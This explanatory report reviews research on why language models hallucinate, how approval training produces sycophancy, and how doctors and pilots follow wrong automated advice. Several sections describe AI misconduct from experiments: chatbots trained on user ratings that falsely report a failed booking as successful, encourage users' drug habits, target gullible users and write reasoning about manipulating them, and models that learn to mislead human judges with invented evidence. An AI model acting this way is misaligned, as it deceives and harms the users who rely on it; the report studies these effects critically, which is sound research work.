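Kalai and colleagues explain the hallucinations that remain by comparing a model to a student in an exam. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.5 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

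If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns none and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right once in 365 tries, has a higher expected score than a blank.

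*Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Penalizing wrong answers reverses the models' ranking. The scores below are per 100 questions, and the last row shows a program that always abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
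| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Accuracy is thus a proxy goal that leaves out the harm of a wrong answer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the omitted attribute (avoiding wrong answers) competes directly with the measured one (accuracy), because the model must either guess or abstain on each doubtful question.

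The *Nature* version adds an experiment on four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The researchers tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. With GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducted 1 point for each wrong answer.

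Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the mitigation they tested improved scores at every penalty, including zero, though at zero they had changed it so that the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain. The models were still quite overconfident when told the rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the mitigation, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have done.

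The argument about grading is sound as an account of the best strategy for someone taking a test, but it does not show that developers' methods follow that strategy, or how much hallucination would disappear if the tests changed. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang worked at the company when they wrote the preprint, and they place part of the responsibility on tests that the whole field uses.

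Even with better tests, people would rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A made-up expansion of an acronym would usually do much less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

In a long conversation, one misleading answer can influence the user's next question and the answer to it, whereas a mistake such as a wrong birthday is usually a single error. In 2026, researchers published a formal model of this influence, with an ideal reasoner as the user.

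Take the man who brings a chatbot his theory of gravity, and suppose the theory is wrong. The model allows only two hypotheses, that the theory is right or that it is wrong, and he begins with even odds. Facts bear on the question only weakly. Each one points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. Every round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The man voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to his belief. If he is 70 per cent convinced of his theory, he speaks up for it 70 per cent of the time.
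2. The world supplies the chatbot with several facts.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report.
4. The man revises his belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much likelier the report would be if that hypothesis were true.

In each round, the chatbot behaves sycophantically with probability π and impartially otherwise. An impartial chatbot reports one of its facts at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. A trusting user assumes π is zero.

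For a trusting user, each confirming message multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each contrary message divides them by 1.5. After five more confirmations than contradictions, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. After twelve more confirmations than contradictions, they are about 130 to 1, or over 99 per cent. His only mistake in reasoning is his assumption about where the messages come from.

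An impartial chatbot can also mislead him by chance. The probability that misleading facts ever outnumber accurate ones by twelve is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. If the chatbot always flatters and is free to invent facts, its messages depend on which opinion he happens to voice early on rather than on the truth, so about half of such users should end up certain of the falsehood.

Flattery becomes dangerous well before it is constant. Once the man is nearly sure of his theory, he voices it in almost every round, so the chance that the next message confirms it is π + 0.4(1 − π). This exceeds one half when π is greater than 1/6. Above that level, confirmations outnumber contradictions and the false belief tends to sustain itself.

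The researchers simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often users became almost certain of the falsehood, an outcome they call catastrophic delusional spiralling. The rate rose with π. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, they also simulated a chatbot that invented facts regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer among trusting users at every π above zero.

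A chatbot that cannot invent anything can still choose which true facts to present. When the man voices his false theory, a fact picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of supporting it. If the chatbot has two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports him is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent, and if it has five, the chance is 92 per cent. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot flattered in only one round in ten.

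Warning the user helps too. The warned user in the model starts by treating every value of π, the rate at which the chatbot flatters, as equally likely, and estimates π and the truth about gravity together. Suppose for simplicity that he settles on a 50 per cent chance of flattery with invented facts. A confirming message then has a probability of 0.8 if his theory is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that he is right by only 1.14. He would need 35 net confirmations to pass 99 per cent, while the trusting user needed 12. A contrary message is as strong evidence for him as for the trusting user, because a flatterer would not have sent it.

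With this warning, spirals became much rarer at every level of flattery. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from about 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to detect. Once the man detects it, he learns little about gravity and stays near even odds. If he knew π exactly, Bayes' rule would cap his chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at 1 in 99. But he has to estimate π from the same messages that concern gravity, and he sometimes estimates it too low.

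A flatterer restricted to true facts misled warned users more effectively than one that could invent them, so the two remedies together worked less well than the warning alone. The rate of spirals stayed below that of trusting users but was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The researchers suggest that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Another possible reason is that a true fact deserves more weight than a possible invention, even from a flatterer. With two facts to choose from and the same 50 per cent suspicion, a confirming message multiplies the odds by 1.38, and 15 net confirmations are enough.

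All these results assume that the chatbot is the man's only source of evidence. A second source could change them a lot or very little, depending on its strength. If the chatbot always confirmed his theory, he would need on average five independent facts of the model's weak kind to cancel each message. A single verdict from a physicist who is right 95 per cent of the time would cancel about seven messages, provided the man still trusted physicists.

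The two hypotheses leave out other ways a real user might respond. He can decide that the question is beyond him, get bored, or notice that praise for his insight contains no facts. He may also reason much worse than the model's user, by forgetting contrary messages or reading support into neutral ones. Some real conversations resemble the simulated ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found chatbots that affirmed users and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. The simulated percentages depend on the strength of the facts and the rates of flattery that the modellers chose, so they don't show how common such conversations are.

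### When checking stops paying

Most people who use a chatbot or an automatic system can check it in some way, but whether they do depends partly on how much effort it takes. A simple rule is to check when the expected loss from an error outweighs the effort of checking, or p × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss if it goes uncaught, and c is the effort.

Suppose an undetected error wastes 20 minutes and a check takes one minute. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, the expected loss without checking is 2 minutes per answer, so checking is worthwhile. If a new version gets only 2 per cent wrong, the expected loss falls to 0.4 minutes. That is less time than a check takes, so a sensible user of the improved system stops checking.

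The improvement can then do little for the accuracy of what the user ends up with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old system was wrong 10 per cent of the time and its user caught 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2.0 per cent of outputs with undetected errors. The new system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but the user catches only 20 per cent of the errors, leaving 1.6 per cent. The system's errors have fallen by four-fifths, but undetected errors have fallen by only one-fifth. If the user stops checking altogether, the undetected rate returns to 2.0 per cent.

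This user may still be better off. With the old system, the user spent 100 minutes checking every 100 answers and lost 40 minutes to undetected errors. With the new one, a user who checks a quarter of the answers and catches 20 per cent of the errors spends 25 minutes checking and loses 32 to errors. Checking less is reasonable as long as the user has the right values for p, L and c.

Users can easily misjudge p because they estimate it from the errors they notice. In the example, the visible error rate fell from 8 per cent with the old system to 0.4 per cent with the new one. Errors therefore seem twenty times rarer, although they are only five times rarer. A user who trusts that impression will check even less and so notice even fewer errors. L also varies from one answer to the next. If an error could waste 1,000 minutes, a 2 per cent risk means an expected loss of 20 minutes, and checking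 is worth the time. A user in the habit of skipping checks on small matters may skip this one too, particularly if the loss will fall on someone else.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why automation changes how much effort checking takes and how well people do it. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks. Designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

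Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. After years of watching the controller, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also doesn't know the current state of the plant well enough. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Engineers now call the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem.

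Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault has grown beyond control, so Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. When a language model gives its guesses and its knowledge in the same confident prose, its errors are hard to notice.

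The checking rule treats attention as available whenever a person decides to check an answer, but Bainbridge's account suggests that it takes continual practice to maintain. Suppose that, after a few years of not checking, the user in the example needs five minutes for a check and catches only 40 per cent of the errors. Even if the system deteriorated to its old error rate of 10 per cent, a check would take five minutes and save only 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.8 minutes on average. The user would therefore not resume checking, although the original reason for stopping had gone.

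Some tasks give the user no good way to check the system's output. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot verify those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A patient who asks a chatbot about a disease because he knows nothing about it is in much the same position, except that he can usually wait a day and ask a doctor.

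*Ironies of Automation* is a short analysis based on other people's studies, and it doesn't estimate how often operators fail to step in. Later experiments measured such failures directly by giving people wrong automated advice. Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea that a solution can make the problem worse to the standard remedies of human factors, including training and written procedures.

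Training is also hardest to justify where it is most needed. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training. An operator who faces one real emergency in ten years cannot learn to handle it on the job, and after nine years without an emergency, training looks like an easy expense to cut.

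## Experiments on systems trained to please, and on the people they flatter

In the formal model of the man with a theory of gravity, the modellers chose how often the chatbot flattered him. A real chatbot gets its tendencies from training, and a real user may or may not be swayed by them. Researchers have studied the training by changing what it rewards, and the effect on users by comparing how people respond to flattering and less flattering chatbots.

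### What human raters reward

To train a chatbot on approval, developers usually build a preference model, a second program that learns from raters' choices to predict which of two answers people will favour. If the raters tend to favour agreeable answers, the preference model can learn that tendency and pass it on to the chatbot.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since superseded, deferred to their users. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they named the right poet if asked directly.

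The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

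In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. The figure was that high in large part because the researchers had picked the false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, though it still preferred the false answer 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but were less reliable on harder questions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from not always being able to tell which argument was sound, rather than from being flattered.

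Approval is only one source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and some forms of it increased during that training. But when they used the preference model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

Agreement is also often correct, as when a user has the right date for a battle. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated deserved agreement from undeserved. In the Anthropic collection, the answer raters preferred was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment,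 whose raters come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

The collections disagreed, however, on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters disfavoured it by 2.3. A developer can therefore reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing different raters or asking them a different question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy a given gap produces. Even a slight preference could matter if training optimises for it strongly enough, as the clicks in the news feed did.

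### Training on the user's own thumbs-up

A developer can also train directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. This feedback is free and fits the commercial aim of keeping customers happy. But the person rating the answer is now the person it affects, and the chatbot can use what that person has revealed about themselves.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the users rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and started the next round with the updated version.

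One set of users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They rated the chatbot lower if it mentioned the error, and after a few rounds it was telling them that the booking had succeeded. Users in therapy-like conversations wanted support for a destructive habit, such as drug use, and the chatbot began to encourage them. It also strongly agreed with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views.

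These users all rewarded bad behaviour, which the researchers considered unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the experiment with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. Suppose 98 users in every 100 reward honest advice and two reward encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone pleases 98 of them, but one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100, so training favours it. When two users differed only in their described character, the trained model advised one sensibly and encouraged the other's habit. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called the susceptible users gullible.

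A chatbot can learn to deceive users in this way without planning to. Its replies vary at random, and some leave out the failed booking. Users rate those replies higher, and training makes similar ones more likely. Selection had the same effect in Krueger and colleagues' guessing task, where none of the programs had to plan ahead. To target a minority of users, the model only has to respond differently to different descriptions of people, which language models already do.

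Some of the evidence looks like planning. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, although its training had not used written reasoning. In these texts, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating users for their own benefit. The researchers do not treat this as proof of intent, because earlier work had found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

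The remedies they tried worked only in part. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original on those tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of travelling, which a filter for lies would miss. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

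The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The researchers reply that a small minority is enough to produce the effect. They also found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

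A chatbot can also adapt to a user without further training if the product gives it notes about that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, the models gave undeserved agreement to 34.2 per cent of messages from writers who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from writers who seemed open to it. The profiles were short and accurate, whereas a commercial product's notes about a customer may be incomplete or wrong.

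### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how approval training affects human judges. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The reward for one version came from a preference model built for this task, and the reward for another came from a preference model built on Chatbot Arena votes. A third model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

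Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students who knew the programming language Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer was produced before or after the training. The table shows how often they approved answers overall and how often they approved wrong ones.

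| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific preference model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. On the stories, judges accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, when random guessing would have accepted half. They spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they had not become lazier. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became more tangled and harder to read,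 and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote.

The training could produce this even if the model had no representation of the person judging its output. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests, and students short of time write easy tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. This fits the view that the two kinds of misleading output arise differently, though the detector's failure doesn't prove that their model had no plan to mislead.

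There is a serious dispute about whether ordinary approval training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut each story to less than a tenth of its typical length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The preference models saw none of the story, so they could not check the facts and could reward an argument only for how it sounded. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to give correct answers.

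The critics gave a newer model the full stories and let it reason before answering. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward then raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although cuts had also affected roughly a third of its problems. Carroll also helped to lead the experiment on thumbs-up training, and the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

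Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. That justifies the blind preference model better than the cut stories, since a chatbot that answers questions about a document can normally read it. The human judgements are still valid as a measurement, and people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment shows what can happen when the model cannot find the truth and the grader cannot check it, but it is poor evidence about approval training in better conditions.

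### The cost of a warm manner

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, which can make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original on tasks where mistakes have consequences. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives an example: most models call the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

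In announcing the results, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm chatbots as up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate false beliefs. The figures in the *Nature* paper are in percentage points. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a fall of 30 per cent leaves it at 56 per cent, while a fall of 30 percentage points leaves it at 50 per cent.

Warmth does not require agreement, since a good doctor can correct a frightened patient kindly. But the two may become linked when a developer has to define warmth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for supportiveness gave credit for validating users' views, and the one for social harmony gave credit for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is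 factually wrong".

They then trained a small model on each of 20 such schemes and on its opposite. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the schemes and 36.9 per cent with their opposites, and it was higher with the scheme in all 20 pairs. The effect was small, and the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 qualities at random, undeserved agreement was higher with the scheme in some pairs and lower in others. These results suggest that a developer could avoid some of the harm with a scheme that rewards kindness and correction together, though neither research team has shown that this would recover all the lost accuracy.

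### What flattery does to people

Most of the experiments on training examine only the chatbot's output. Wen and colleagues did use human judges, but paid them to assess answers about other people's stories, whereas a person who asks for advice about their own quarrel has a personal stake in the answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving somebody or breaking the law. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Compared with participants who used a less flattering chatbot, those who used a flattering one were more convinced that they were right and less willing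 to take responsibility or repair the relationship, even after a single interaction. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Since the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the flattery very probably caused these differences, but they are only differences in what people reported straight afterwards. Someone who has no intention of apologising may cool down and do so a few days later, and someone who intends to apologise may never do it. The "dependence" in the title is likewise inferred from trust and a stated wish to return. Those may lead to dependence, but a single session cannot show that a person has stopped checking or finds it hard to stop using the chatbot. Not every participant who became more confident was mistaken, either, because some people in a quarrel are in the right.

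People's preference for the flattering chatbot makes the simulated users in the thumbs-up experiment more believable. If people like an answer that has just made them less willing to apologise, training the next version on their ratings will produce more answers like it.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured performance instead of intentions. In the study, 24 novices debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and the other much less so. Each participant used both, so the comparison did not depend on who was assigned to which chatbot. With the sycophantic one, participants were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time following unhelpful replies. Most did not notice that it was excessively agreeable, so they could not discount its flattery the way the warned user in the formal model did. A sample of 24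 is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and novices debugging for an afternoon may behave differently from people who have learned a chatbot's weaknesses over months.

### A chatbot that argued back

Conversation with a chatbot can also weaken a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, but changed little among people who talked with the chatbot about something unrelated. The reduction persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

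This is strong evidence that chatbots don't inevitably feed delusions. In one respect it is stronger than the evidence on flattery, because the researchers later checked whether the change had lasted. It is also evidence that people can accept things they don't want to hear, since many participants became less sure of a theory they had chosen themselves after a machine contradicted it.

The most important design difference is the chatbot's task. Costello and colleagues instructed theirs to change the user's mind with evidence, whereas the flattering chatbots sided with the user. Both tailored their replies to the person, so tailoring cannot explain the harm. A model that can rebut someone's particular reasons for believing in a conspiracy could presumably use the same skill to give them better reasons to believe in it.

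The topics also differed. Investigators, journalists and engineers have written at length about popular conspiracy theories, so a language model has plenty of accurate material to draw on. For a private quarrel, it has no published facts and only one side's account. A chatbot told to argue against the user in a quarrel might talk them out of a justified complaint. Telling it to ask what the other person would say seems safer.

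Costello and colleagues also chose the chatbot for their participants and paid them to take part. At home, a believer can close the conversation after the first objection or switch to a chatbot that agrees. The experiment shows that many believers will respond to good evidence if they stay to hear it, but it could not measure how many would seek out such a conversation, or return the next day to a chatbot that had told them they were wrong.

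## Experiments on people who follow wrong automated advice

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have a reason to enjoy a flattering answer, but people also follow wrong automated advice when they have no such reason. A radiologist, for example, can repeat an error made by the software that helps her read a scan. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1990s with one basic design. Volunteers make a series of decisions with an automated aid, and the experimenters, who know the right answers, choose where the aid goes wrong. For comparison, other volunteers decide without the aid or with a version that makes no mistakes.

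Comparing people who use an automated aid with people who have none shows whether the aid helps overall. It doesn't show how much harm the aid's errors do, which experimenters can measure by comparing a faulty aid with a faultless one. An aid can leave people better off on average even though its errors do them a lot of harm.

### Bad advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as the driver did when he trusted his route planner over the "road closed" sign. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

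*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions, while others did the same monitoring without it. Participants with the computer missed events when it failed to prompt them, and they did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

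Professional pilots make these errors too. In another simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert followed its instruction to shut down an engine. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Asking professionals how they would handle a bad alert is therefore a poor way to predict what they would do. Having a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce the bias.

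Most of the medical experiments since then study errors of commission, which are easier to stage. A researcher can give a doctor a wrong diagnosis in a minute, but may need a long uneventful period to produce a lapse of attention.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical case, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

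| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did much better than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced were 37 percentage points less accurate than with right suggestions. Because the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, this drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The error rate of 30 per cent was also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept.

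The people who could benefit most from an aid may also be the most exposed to its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly helped less-experienced physicians but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model markedly reduced the benefit.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which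 the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9 per cent with clean advice and 73.3 per cent with faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice contained planted errors in only three of the six cases. If those three accounted for the whole difference, scores on them fell by about 28 points on average.

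Every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical decision aids, covers 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but in some of the studies people agreed with it less often than with right advice, and experts were less likely to follow it.

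A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not.

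The comparison with unassisted doctors suggests that the assistant accounts for about 17 percentage points of these cases, and with so few doctors even that could be chance. Counting only the assisted doctors' results would overstate the assistant's effect, at more than half of these cases, because doctors and language models probably find the same cases hard. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

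### When the errors are rare or the patients real

Planted errors make bad advice common enough to study, but they can't show how much harm it does in ordinary use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used an aid that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. The aid's errors misled pathologists into adopting them in 12 observations, which is 0.2 per cent of the total but a tenth of the cases where the aid was wrong. A low rate of harm can therefore be due to an accurate aid as much as to vigilant users.

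Evidence from clinics is less precise. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, reports that evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the system's responses, or 7.8 per cent. Clinicians appeared to have followed the advice fully in 25 of these cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Two-thirds of the 115 recommendations raised only minor concerns. The evaluators inferred what clinicians had done, and some clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway, as the unassisted Spanish doctors often did.

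*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that specialists copied the assessments a chatbot prepared for them before consultations. If they had pasted the assessments into their notes, those notes should have differed from notes on patients without the chatbot, but a classifier did barely better than chance at telling them apart. This rules out wholesale copying, though a specialist could adopt an occasional wrong suggestion without making the notes look different overall.

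### Good advice that does not reach the decision

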